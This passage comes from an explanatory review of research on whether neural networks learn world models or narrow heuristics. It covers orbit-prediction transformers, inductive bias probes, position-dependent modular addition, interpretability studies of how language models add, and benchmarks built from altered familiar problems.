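The original verdict is better supported for the network trained on shortest routes. Beckmann and colleagues could identify the position with that level of reliability at only 12.7 per cent of intersections, although the network encoded the direction of the destination. Its training data contained only efficient routes, which give little information about what to do after a wrong turn. Othello networks show the same effect of narrow training. One trained on championship games failed as soon as Vafa and colleagues forced unusual moves, while one trained on artificially generated games kept playing almost perfectly.

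### Predicting orbits

In the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which let him predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that also governs falling apples and tides. For a planet and a sun with masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r, the force is

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where G is a constant. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network that learns to predict orbits also learns something like Newton's law.

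They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded the positions of all the bodies at regular intervals of a week or six months. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. The transformer had 109 million weights, about as many as a small language model of 2019. To make the task resemble predicting words, they divided the range of each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol.

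The network's predictions of orbits in new solar systems accounted for more than 99.99 per cent of the variation in position. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that repeated the last position. Every system obeyed Newton's law, so learning the law could explain this accuracy, but these results did not show whether the network would use the law on a different task.

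### The inductive bias probe

Vafa and colleagues test for a world model with an *inductive bias probe*, which examines how a network generalizes when it learns a new task. If the network has learned the states of its world, the way it generalizes should depend on those states. Unlike the probes used on Othello-GPT, this one does not read the network's internal activity.

The simplest example is a walker on a line of five positions, starting at position 1. Each input is a list of moves, which can be left, right or stay. "Right, right, left" and "right, stay" both end at position 2, so they lead to the same state.

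1. The researchers give each position a random label, 0 or 1, and use these to label 100 lists of moves.
2. They fine-tune a copy of the network on the labelled lists and record its answers for other lists.
3. They repeat this with 100 sets of random labels, starting from the original network each time.

Let φ(x) be the true state after the moves x, and m_D(x) the network's answer for x after fine-tuning on the dataset D. The two scores are

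R-IB = P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′) )

D-IB = 1 − P( m_D(x) = m_D(x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′) )

where the probabilities cover random datasets and random pairs of inputs. R-IB measures whether the network *respects* states, giving the same answer to lists that end in the same place. D-IB measures whether it *distinguishes* them. Both are necessary, because a network that always answered 1 would respect states perfectly without distinguishing any. Two different positions often receive the same random label, so Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores to make 1 perfect and 0 uninformative.

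| Network | Line of five positions: respects / distinguishes | Othello: respects / distinguishes |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, no earlier training | 0.27 / 0.74 | 0.71 / 0.84 |
| Transformer trained to predict moves | 0.48 / 0.68 | 0.70 / 0.62 |
| LSTM (an older design) trained to predict moves | 0.78 / 0.92 | 0.56 / 0.61 |

Both trained networks nearly always predicted legal moves. On Othello, however, the transformer was no better at respecting states after learning to predict moves, and it was worse at distinguishing them. Vafa and colleagues found that all the networks tended to give similar answers for different boards that allowed the same legal moves. When they trained one network to output the whole board, it often got the board wrong but still got the legal moves right, so it seems to have recovered enough of the board for the task it was trained on.

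The probe does not capture everything that training contributed. Vafa and colleagues also fine-tuned the Othello networks to judge which colour had more discs on the board. The transformer trained to predict moves was right 96 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent for one without that training, so it must have learned something useful about the board despite its poor scores. Beckmann and colleagues give another reason for caution. In the random-walk street network, intersections with the same legal turns had similar internal patterns, but the network still had an accurate map. The similarity even helped, because a turn chosen for the wrong intersection was more likely to be legal at the actual one.

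### Five laws of gravity

For planets, the state consists of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, which vary continuously. Vafa and colleagues therefore measured how well the network's answer for one orbit predicted its answer for another, and compared this with the same measurement for an "oracle", a simple learner that is given the true state. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

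They also fine-tuned the network to predict forces. For the planets of our own solar system, they gave it 1 per cent of the true forces, and its predictions of the rest were poor. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems and used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of its predictions, each representing a different galaxy. The formulas included

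F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

F ∝ sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁)

and none resembled Newton's law. Applied to the oracle's predictions, the same search recovered the correct law all five times.

A planet's mass barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could hardly have inferred the mass from the orbit. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by including two correct forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that the network only had to account for distance. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses. The search then returned a force proportional to m₁/eʳ, which is also wrong.

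Vafa and colleagues concluded that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics and behaved as if it built a different law for each sample. The poor force predictions are good evidence that it did not apply Newton's law, but the five formulas are weaker evidence that it applied five other laws. Symbolic regression returns a formula even when no short one fits, and inaccurate predictions can easily produce different formulas for different samples. The comparison with the oracle shows that the regression works on good predictions, but the oracle did not have to infer the state from a list of positions.

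### The 2026 reply

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced the failure to choices in how the network was designed and trained. Their explanation has three parts.

A transformer represents each symbol, here a bin of positions, by a list of numbers that starts out random. Neighbouring bins are therefore no more alike at first than bins on opposite sides of the solar system, and the network has to learn their order from data. Liu and colleagues examined the network that Vafa and colleagues had released and looked for the direction in its lists of numbers that best matched the true coordinates. The match had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be perfect. A circular orbit became a fuzzy cloud of points in the network's representation. Newton's law of gravitation depends on distance, which the network could not calculate accurately without accurate positions.

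In experiments with simple waves, they found that the remaining error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training symbols. Doubling the number of bins therefore takes about 2.2 times as much data to keep the map equally good. Larger internal lists hardly helped beyond a small size. Using fewer bins helped a great deal, but very wide bins make predictions coarse. Another solution was to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers.

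**Accumulating errors.** Vafa and colleagues had found that representing positions as ordinary numbers worked worse than using bins. Liu and colleagues explain that this happens because a network predicting a long orbit has to use its own predictions as inputs, so a small error at one step makes the next step worse. In their first networks' predictions, planets soon fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. Liu and colleagues corrected this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so that the network learned to predict well from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers gave better predictions than bins at every training set size they tried.

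The improved network still did not calculate forces precisely. When it received up to 100 past positions, probes of its activity recovered the dimensions and orientation of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998, but the force with only about 0.9. The network was apparently fitting an ellipse to the whole path and continuing it, as Kepler might have done. When Liu and colleagues limited the network to the last two positions, probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with only about 0.9.

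Two positions are enough because, for a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + a Δt²

where a is the planet's acceleration, the force divided by its mass. Suppose a planet circles at distance 1 from the sun, in units where the acceleration there is 1, and Δt is 0.2. It moves from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0). If it went on in a straight line at the same speed, it would reach (1.020, 0.199), but it actually reaches (0.980, 0.199). The difference of 0.040 is the sun's pull, 1 × 0.2². At other distances the pull is different, so a network that sees only two positions has to work out the force in some form to predict well.

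### Kepler's model and Newton's

The reply refutes the general claim that training networks to predict sequences yields only heuristics. Networks trained simply to predict the next position encoded either the exact geometry of an orbit or the force behind it, depending on how much of the past they were given. The reply does not refute Vafa and colleagues' finding that their own network predicted orbits very accurately but predicted forces badly. Accurate prediction alone therefore does not show which structure a network has learned, or how well that structure will work on another task.

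Finding the force in the two-position network is also less surprising than it first appears, because the design left the network few other ways to succeed. Liu and colleagues describe the two-position limit as a simple assumption that the future depends only on the recent past, but they chose it because they knew the form of Newton's law. Their solar systems were simpler than those in the original data, too. Each had one planet, and the sun's pull at a given distance was always the same. In the original data the sun's mass varied, and a network would need at least three positions to estimate it.

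The two teams also measured different things. Liu and colleagues used probes to show that the force can be read from a network's activity, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network would use the force when it learned a new task. Liu and colleagues' reply would be stronger if a two-position network, fine-tuned on a few forces, correctly predicted forces in unfamiliar solar systems.

Liu and colleagues found that longer contexts gave better long-range predictions, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a force calculated from two. The network with Kepler's model was therefore better at the task it was trained on. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu compares this with catching a ball. People can predict where a ball will land by extending its curve, without solving Newton's equations. He concludes that "world models are not unique" and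 that only more varied tasks would distinguish them. Extending an ellipse works for one planet around one sun, but it fails when several bodies pull strongly on one another and their motion becomes chaotic. Newton's law covers both cases. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that calculates forces would cope much better with such unfamiliar cases.

Kepler's model is hard to classify as either a template or a skill. It applies to ellipses of every size and shape, far more than a stored list of orbits could cover, but it describes only one kind of motion. Further tests on ordinary planets would not reveal its limits, no matter how many were run.

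### Addition that depends on where the sum is

A network can also learn a rule that works for new pairs of numbers, but only when they appear at one position in the text. Yudin (2026), in *Mitigating Position-Shift Failures in Text-Based Modular Arithmetic*, trained small transformers to add two numbers from 0 to 96 and give the remainder after division by 97. For example, 60 + 50 = 110, so the answer is 13. He trained the models on half of the 9,409 ordered pairs and tested them on pairs from the other half, so they could not simply have memorised the answers.

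On unseen pairs in the usual format, accuracy averaged 96.8 per cent over three training runs. Yudin then placed filler text in front of the sum, so that it started at one of seven positions in the line. Average accuracy fell to 14.9 per cent. The network scored 99 per cent when the sum came at the start of the line and about 1 per cent, roughly what guessing would give, at each of the other six positions.

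The network probably failed because of how it represented order. It learned a separate list of numbers for each position in the line, and in training the digits appeared only near the beginning. The network had learned something general about adding, since it handled new pairs, but training had not taught it that moving a sum eight characters along doesn't change the answer.

Yudin repaired much of the damage by changing the training:

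- *Varied positions.* Filler text moved the sum around, at first between positions 10 and 30 and finally anywhere from 10 to 70.
- *Consistent answers.* The network received four versions of each sum and a penalty whenever its outputs for them differed.
- *Varied wording.* Some sums came inside ordinary sentences as well as after filler text.
- *Markers.* Special symbols showed where the sum began and ended.

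| Training | Usual format | Seven positions, average | New wordings, no markers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.8% | 14.9% | 1.2% |
| Varied positions and consistent answers | 96.5% | 71.7% | 60.3% |
| All four changes | 96.0% | 73.7% | 80.5% |

The new wordings also moved the sum to different places, so the original 1.2 per cent reflects both changes. This explains why varying the positions alone raised the score on new wordings to 60.3 per cent. The network trained with all four changes got 94.5 per cent right when the new wordings included the markers.

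The repaired networks worked at more positions, but still failed outside their training range. With all four changes, accuracy was about 97 per cent or better at the five tested positions from 16 onwards, but only 22 per cent at position 8 and 5 per cent at the very start, where the original network had been nearly perfect. Yudin had deliberately excluded those two positions from training. A person who can add does not need to practise at each place on a page. Yudin also tried representing order by the distance between characters, but that network failed to learn even the usual format.

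### Success beyond the training range

Other small networks have extended a procedure well past their training data. In *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning*, Altabaa, Chen and colleagues (2025) used arithmetic problems in which some values depend on others. For example, if x₇ = 20 and x₄₂ = 2, then x₂₃ = x₇ + x₄₂ = 22, and a later line may multiply x₂₃ by another value. All answers are remainders after division by 23. They trained on problems with up to 32 values and tested on problems with up to 128, counting a problem as solved only if every value was right.

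That is a demanding test. A network that got each value right 99 per cent of the time, independently of the others, would solve 72 per cent of problems with 32 values but only 28 per cent of those with 128. Networks trained in the usual way to write out the steps did well within the training range and then got rapidly worse as the problems grew. The team's own design solved the larger problems perfectly. It combined four features:

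- The network applies the same layers again and again, and does so more times for larger problems.
- Training corrects the intermediate values as well as the final ones.
- After each round, the network converts its internal values to a fixed set of symbols, so that small inaccuracies do not build up.
- It learns to detect and correct its own mistakes.

This shows that a transformer can learn a procedure that works far beyond its training examples. It is weaker evidence that a transformer can discover one on its own, because the researchers already knew how to solve the problems and built much of that method into the network and its training. Most people learn long multiplication in a similar way, from someone who already knows the steps.

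Less direct help can work too. *Extrapolation by Association* (2025) reports that networks trained only on addition failed on numbers longer than those in training. When the same networks also trained on related tasks with longer inputs, they could often add longer numbers. But the results varied noticeably between training runs that differed only in their random starting point, much as they did in the underspecification experiments of D'Amour and colleagues. *Position as Probability* (2025) lists several other successes, including a network that trained on 20-digit additions and got 97.9 per cent of 100-digit ones right. Its input marked each digit's place, the kind of information that Yudin's first network lacked.

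### From small models to large ones

One clear result from a small model can refute a general claim. The orbit network of Vafa and colleagues shows that near-perfect prediction does not guarantee that a model has learned the underlying law, and Altabaa and colleagues' network shows that transformers are not confined to the problem sizes they trained on. Neither result establishes how often large language models succeed or fail, since those models have many times more weights and far more varied training data, including textbooks that state Newton's law outright.

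Small models are also good for finding causes, because researchers can retrain them many times. But a cause may be specific to a model's design. The problem with using 7,000 bins, for example, matters for a large model only if it represents quantities in a similar way. Liu and colleagues think the problem may be widespread, because language models break numbers into separate symbols. But a large model could also learn the order of numbers from the huge amount of text about them.

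A common criticism of small models is that their results may not hold in large ones, or may hold there for a different reason. In *When I say "toy models", what do I mean?*, Liu responds to this by proposing to move from small models to large ones in short steps, changing only the network or only the data each time. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, took one such step by training seven language models on Othello, including the much larger LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. All seven learned the layout of the board and represented it in similar ways. The finding about Othello-GPT therefore does not depend on one small network, though the data were still only lists of moves in a simple game.

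Some failures persist in newer systems. *AnyGoal* (2026) tested several families of current world models, networks trained to predict the results of actions so that an agent can plan. One model trained on Push-T, a task in which an agent pushes a T-shaped block, did badly on a variant called Avoid-T. The variant required only familiar movements, and every state and action was familiar on its own, but the combinations were new.

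Vafa and colleagues also tried their orbit problem on three large reasoning models from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from each of five solar systems, along with ten correct forces per system, and asked it to predict the remaining forces. The prompt described a planet orbiting a sun but did not mention that the numbers were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The test was small, and newer models have since replaced the three it used. The result also differs in meaning from the small network's failure, because Newton's law was almost certainly in the large models' training text. They probably failed either to recognise that the law applied to these numbers or to carry out the calculation.

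## What inspection of trained models' internals shows

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability examine what happens inside a model between input and output. They try to determine whether the model had stored a correct answer or calculated it, and whether a wrong answer arose because the model lacked the right procedure, failed to start it or made an error while carrying it out. The answer alone is not enough to distinguish these cases. Addition suits this work because the correct answer is always known and several methods lead to it.

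### Reading, changing and tracing

Each layer of a language model turns every word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called activations. Researchers can read these with a probe, a small predictor like the one that recovered the board from Othello-GPT. They can also change activations, either by replacing some with zeros or averages (*ablation*) or by copying in activations from a different input (*activation patching*). For example, while a model is working on 226 − 68, researchers can replace the activations in one part of it with those from 21 + 17. If 38 becomes a more likely answer, that part affects the result. Tracing a circuit means finding the set of parts that together produce an answer and checking that the model still works when the other parts are disabled.

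A successful probe shows only that information is present. The information may be left over from earlier processing and play no further role, as the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out. For example, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) trained small networks on nested brackets such as ([{}]), where each closing bracket must match the most recent one still open. A probe could read the depth of nesting from the activations, but removing the depth information hardly affected accuracy. Blocking the one attention link from a closing bracket to its partner cut accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, compared with about 1 point for a random link. Further tests suggested that depth did help to direct the attention, so even when removing information barely changes accuracy, this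 does not prove that the model never uses it.

Probes can also miss information that affects a model's output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes image models that count objects. Swapping certain middle-layer activations changed the count, although probes found little information about the count there. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that the internal features of a language model that best match a truth probe need not be the ones that affect its answer.

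### Addition by many narrow rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models do arithmetic with numbers up to a few hundred. In Meta's Llama 3 8B, they traced the final stages of the calculation to about 200 neurons in each later layer, or 1.5 per cent of that layer's neurons. Each of these neurons responds to some pattern in the numbers and raises the scores of certain answers. For example, one responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180, so for 226 − 68 it raises the scores of the correct answer, 158, and the numbers around it.

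Several loose rules can together determine a single answer. For example, if rules about the answer's range and last digit leave only 158, 168 and 178, a rule that the answer has a remainder of 2 when divided by 3 leaves only 158. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to rules such as those about ranges, remainders and digit patterns. Disabling all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on the problems it covered by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy fell less on problems the rule didn't cover.

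The problems the model got wrong had, on average, more neurons whose rules applied than the problems it got right, although the researchers had expected it to fail where too few rules applied. It failed because those neurons gave the correct answer slightly too little support. The model's mistakes therefore do not mark a clean boundary like the edge of a printed multiplication table.

Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics" rather than an algorithm or memorised sums. But they chose the categories of heuristics after looking at the neurons' activity, so they could have missed a more unified method. Llama 3 also represents each number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, which makes it hard for the model to add digit by digit as people do on paper.

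### Addition by rotation

In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) argue that models use a more unified method to add. They tested three models on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and found that the activations for a number fit a helix, which combines four circles with a line that tracks the number's size. The circles have 2, 5, 10 and 100 positions, and a number's position on each circle is its remainder after division by the number of positions.

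On such circles, adding numbers means adding angles. In 36 + 59, the first number sits at place 6 on the circle of ten, where places are 36° apart, so its angle is 216°. The second sits at place 9, or 324°. The angles add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°, the position of 5. On the circle of a hundred, where places are 3.6° apart, the angles are 129.6° and 212.4°, which add up to 342°, the position of 95.

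To test whether the models use the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark replaced the activations for a number with values calculated from the helix formula. In GPT-J, this raised the score of the correct sum by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the real activations and 6.1 for a standard statistical summary of the same size. The helix did worse than the summary on multiplication by 1.5, so it does not capture everything the model represents about numbers.

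Circular patterns would be weak evidence without such a test. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and even in a simple count of how often each number occurs in text. One network of an older design had a stronger ten-number pattern than a transformer trained on the same data, yet a probe of that network's representations identified a number's last digit no better than chance.

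The rules and the rotations may be two descriptions of the same parts. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as which month comes six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 into February. It uses the same mechanism for weekdays, hours and plain sums. Much of the computation happens in 28 neurons in one layer. Disabling them cut accuracy on plain sums from 95 to 24 per cent, while disabling all the others in that layer left it at 86 per cent. The 28 neurons form groups, one for each circle. A neuron that responds to every fifth or tenth total looks like a narrow rule by itself, but its group's combined output gives the right position on the circle.

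Feucht and colleagues could also change the month the model gave by moving its activations around the circles, but only after enlarging the circles to about ten times their natural size. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary from Goodfire, where some of the team work, therefore calls the account "compelling, but incomplete".

### One sum along two paths

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in 2024, adds numbers. Single neurons often respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement model with 30 million features that are easier to label. They traced how these features affected one another on a given input, then tested the result by suppressing or swapping features in the original model. In one test, the model was completing a sentence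 about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and swapping the features for Texas with those for California changed its answer from Austin to Sacramento.

For 36 + 59, they found two paths running in parallel:

1. On the approximate path, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92.
2. On the exact path, features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5.
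3. Later features combine the two results and produce 95.

Of the numbers ending in 5, 95 is the closest to 92, so nothing needs to be carried. If the paths combine this simply, a poor estimate should cause errors of exactly ten. For example, an estimate of 89 would give 85 instead of 95. The two paths resemble the circles of a hundred and of ten, since neighbouring numbers are hard to tell apart on a large circle and easier on a small one. This is only a resemblance, because the teams studied different models with different tools.

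The feature for 6 + 9 also works outside plain sums. It was active when the model predicted the year in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The first volume appeared in 1960, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for 9 + 9, the prediction became 1998. One internal cause thus serves several tasks, which is the kind of evidence Budding looks for in her argument for tacit knowledge.

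Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. They also say that the cases they published are successes, and that their accounts of these cases simplify what the model does. The trace is therefore good evidence that the two paths exist, but not that they are the whole mechanism.

### The model's own account

The researchers then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens, which is the method taught in school. But the trace for this conversation contained the same two paths as before. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, whereas its way of adding developed separately as training adjusted its weights.

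The mismatch shows that a fluent explanation may not describe the process that produced the answer. Someone who believed the model's explanation would expect answers to be off by ten only in sums that need carrying, but a poor estimate could also cause that error in 32 + 43, which needs no carrying. The model may still be good at adding, just as Ryle's sailor boy ties knots well without being able to describe how. It might also carry when it writes out a sum step by step.

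This was one exchange with one model, and a model's reports about itself can improve. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) describes a model that learned to make decisions and was asked to describe how it made them. After 1,000 training steps, its decisions correlated at 0.82 with the correct ones, but its descriptions correlated at only 0.25 with its decisions. By step 3,000 the figures were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to describe itself. A description can match behaviour by coincidence, so the paper also proposes testing whether the same internal mechanism produces both.

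### Locating a failure

Internal evidence is especially useful when a model succeeds at one step and fails at the next. Llama 3.1 8B often gets questions such as "twenty months after October" wrong. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from these failed attempts into the model's run on a plain addition problem, and in 63 per cent of cases the model then gave the correct total for the original question. In this example the total is 30, because October is month 10. In those cases the model had added correctly but had not converted the total into the right month, here June.

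*Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (Todd, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) measured how far this ability extends. The model answered every question correctly when the total was 12 or less, but only 36.3 per cent of all questions with totals up to 96. Fine-tuning on totals up to 24 raised accuracy across the full range to 71.9 per cent, with most of the gain on totals up to 36.

They also trained the model to make its internal number circles more regular, without giving it any correct answers, and accuracy rose to 73.3 per cent. Copying the improved circles into the original model raised accuracy only to 37.3 per cent, so the training must have changed something else that affected accuracy, even though it targeted only the circles.

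Changing how a problem is written can also cause failures. Llama 3 8B solved 97 per cent of test multiplications written as computer code, 75 per cent of those in ordinary symbols and 65 per cent of those in word problems. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, found that many of the same neurons handle all three formats. When the model solved a problem in one format and failed in another, they copied these neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. This corrected more than 97 per cent of the failed additions and subtractions and 80 to 85 per cent of the failed multiplications.

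Naganna and colleagues conclude that the formats put shared neurons into different states rather than using separate circuits. That is plausible, but the copied activations may already have contained the answer. If so, the repair shows that the shared neurons can deliver an answer in any format, but doesn't explain why one format left them in the wrong state.

### What changes when the input is unfamiliar

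*At the Edge of Understanding* reports what changed inside the small model trained on typo-free stories as the researchers added typos to its input. They used a tool called a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that rewrites a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. If x is the list of activations, the autoencoder calculates

z = ReLU(Wx + b) and x̂ = Dz

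where z lists the strengths of the features, ReLU turns negative values into zero, and x̂ is the attempt to rebuild x. W, b and D are learned. Training penalises both the rebuilding error and the total strength of the features. Here the autoencoder turned 512 activations into 4,096 possible features.

As the share of words with typos rose, the number of different features active in a passage rose almost in proportion. With a typo in every word, nearly 30 per cent more features were active than in clean text. The researchers combined two signs of unfamiliarity into an "energy score":

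F(x) = ‖x − x̂‖² / s + Σ zᵢ log((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

The first term is the reconstruction error divided by s, its usual size. In the second, pᵢ is the share of training examples on which feature i is active, so rare features add more to the score. The average score was 528 for clean text and 569 when half the words had typos. When a fifth of the words had typos, the scores overlapped considerably with those for clean text, so the score is better for comparing sets of text than for judging a single passage.

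The researchers interpret the extra features as spurious concepts that the model infers from unfamiliar text. They trained the autoencoder on clean stories too, so a simpler possibility is that it needs more features to describe any activations unlike those in its training data, whatever the model is doing with them.

They also added typos to MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. With typos in 5 per cent of the words, Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent, even though its written reasoning usually suggested that it had detected the typos. More features became active in Llama as its accuracy fell, but this does not show that the additional features caused the errors. GPT-4o mini's loss of accuracy was not proportional to the share of words with typos. It lost about 7 points when 5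 per cent of the words had typos and only 6 more when three-quarters did.

In a more direct test, the researchers trained Llama to use the same features for error-filled speech transcripts as it used for clean versions of the same passages. Its score on questions about the transcripts rose from 49 to 58 per cent. But its score on the clean passages rose almost as much, from 60 to 68 per cent, so most of the gain was not specific to unfamiliar input.

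### Memorised content and general procedures

*From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature* (2025) describes an attempt to separate what a model has memorised from what it can work out. The method uses curvature, which measures how sharply a model's error rises when its weights shift slightly in a given direction. Each memorised passage is sensitive to shifts in its own directions. When curvature is averaged over many passages, these directions look flat, while directions that support general abilities remain moderately curved. Removing the flat directions impaired recitation of memorised text, as expected, but also arithmetic and the recall of facts.

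A model may therefore use memorised content even when it solves new arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 + 9 is in effect one entry in a memorised table of single-digit sums, and the model uses it to add numbers of many sizes, much as a person doing long multiplication reuses a small set of memorised products.

A model can memorise more without generalising less. In *Memory Dial* (2026), models trained under more pressure to memorise reproduced chosen training examples more exactly than otherwise identical models trained under less pressure, while outputs on unseen examples remained stable. *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (2026) argues that many realistic tasks require one network to both memorise and generalise.

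### Are heuristics the opposite of skill?

The arithmetic studies can be read as showing that a model with a bag of heuristics only imitates the ability to add. Column addition works for numbers of any length, but no collection of rules about ranges and remainders is guaranteed to. More training does not necessarily replace the rules with a better method. Nikankin and colleagues examined one model, Pythia-6.9B, at intervals during its training and found that it relied on heuristics from the earliest stage at which it could do arithmetic well, with no sign of a different method before or after.

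On the other reading, human skill may be built in much the same way. Many people have memorised single-digit sums and can narrow down an answer with estimates and rules about odd and even numbers. If their skill consists of such parts working together, finding similar parts in a model is not evidence that the model lacks skill. The comparison is loose, because nobody has traced a person's mental arithmetic neuron by neuron, and Lindsey and colleagues note that other parts of Claude's method differ from standard human methods.

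The second reading is right that narrow parts can make up a broad ability, but the important questions are how widely the combination works and what happens when it fails. A person who has both an estimate and an exact result can compare them and start again if they conflict. In the trace of 36 + 59, the model uses the estimate to produce the answer but not to check it, although a model that writes out its steps has a chance to check them.

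Two steps of the same task can generalize to different degrees. Llama 3.1 8B uses the same addition mechanism for numbers, months, weekdays and hours, so that mechanism is more than a template for one kind of question. The step that converts totals into months is much closer to a template, because it is reliable only for totals that don't go past December.

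## Large models on altered versions of familiar questions

Most outsiders cannot inspect a commercial model's internals, but they can change a question and see whether the answer changes as it should. Researchers take a question that a model answers well and alter it without changing the reasoning it requires. They may reword it, replace its numbers, change a convention such as the base of arithmetic, or lengthen the problem. A model with a general ability should still answer correctly, whereas one relying on a template may give the answer to the original question.

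In 2023 and 2024, language models scored much lower on altered versions of familiar questions than on the originals, which led some researchers to conclude that the models do not really reason. Others have since found faults in these tests, and the strongest models of 2026 mostly do much better on them.

### Unfamiliar conventions

In base nine, 27 + 62 = 100. The units add up to nine, so one writes 0 and carries 1. With the carried 1, the next column also adds up to nine, so one does the same again. Someone who ignored the base would answer 89, which is not a base-nine number because base nine has no digit 9.

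In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used sums like this in one of 11 tasks with changed rules. Other tasks used a version of the programming language Python that counts list positions from one instead of zero, chords for a guitar with retuned strings, and chess openings with the knights and bishops swapped. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2, four leading models of the time.

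A model might fail such a task only because it had not understood the new rule. To check for this, Wu and colleagues added a much simpler question about each rule, such as which number follows 18 in base nine (the answer is 20). They also tried to keep the altered tasks as hard as the originals. Base nine works well for this because adding two random digits requires a carry 44 per cent of the time, compared with 45 per cent in base ten.

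The models did better than chance on most of the altered tasks, but consistently and substantially worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues concluded that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures that worked only under the usual conditions. The evidence supports this conclusion, although a drop in performance does not always mean that a model relies on such procedures. Most adults would probably add more slowly and less accurately in base nine too, because they have practised only in base ten.

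*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) describes a similar test in which two smaller models had to apply rules that contradict known facts. Accuracy fell from 74.8 to 41.2 per cent in the model with 7 billion weights, and from 64.2 to 36.0 per cent in the one with 3 billion. In their written reasoning, the models tended to repeat what they had memorised instead of applying the new rule.

Other early studies kept the rules the same and varied how common the numbers or answers were. In 2022, Yasaman Razeghi and colleagues found that models calculated more accurately with numbers that occurred more often in their training text. In 2023, Thomas McCoy and colleagues asked GPT-4 to decode messages in a simple cipher. It succeeded 51 per cent of the time when the message was a likely sequence of words, but only 13 per cent when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding procedure was the same. GPT-4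 seems to have favoured plausible messages. People do this when they read bad handwriting, which usually helps but misleads them when the writer meant something odd.

### New names and numbers

GSM8K is a collection of about 8,000 school mathematics problems that need only basic arithmetic. By 2024 many models could solve most of them, but the problems were public and might have been in the training data. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 5,000 new problems and tested 25 models on them.

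They also changed the length of the problems. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first ten minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, for a total of $31. A longer version lowers the rate to $0.30 after 25 minutes, which reduces the total to $24. The longest version adds a 25 per cent discount on bills over $10, which reduces it to $18.

In a further test, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190. OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

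| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two added clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 95.0% | 91.7% | 72.4% | 54.1% |
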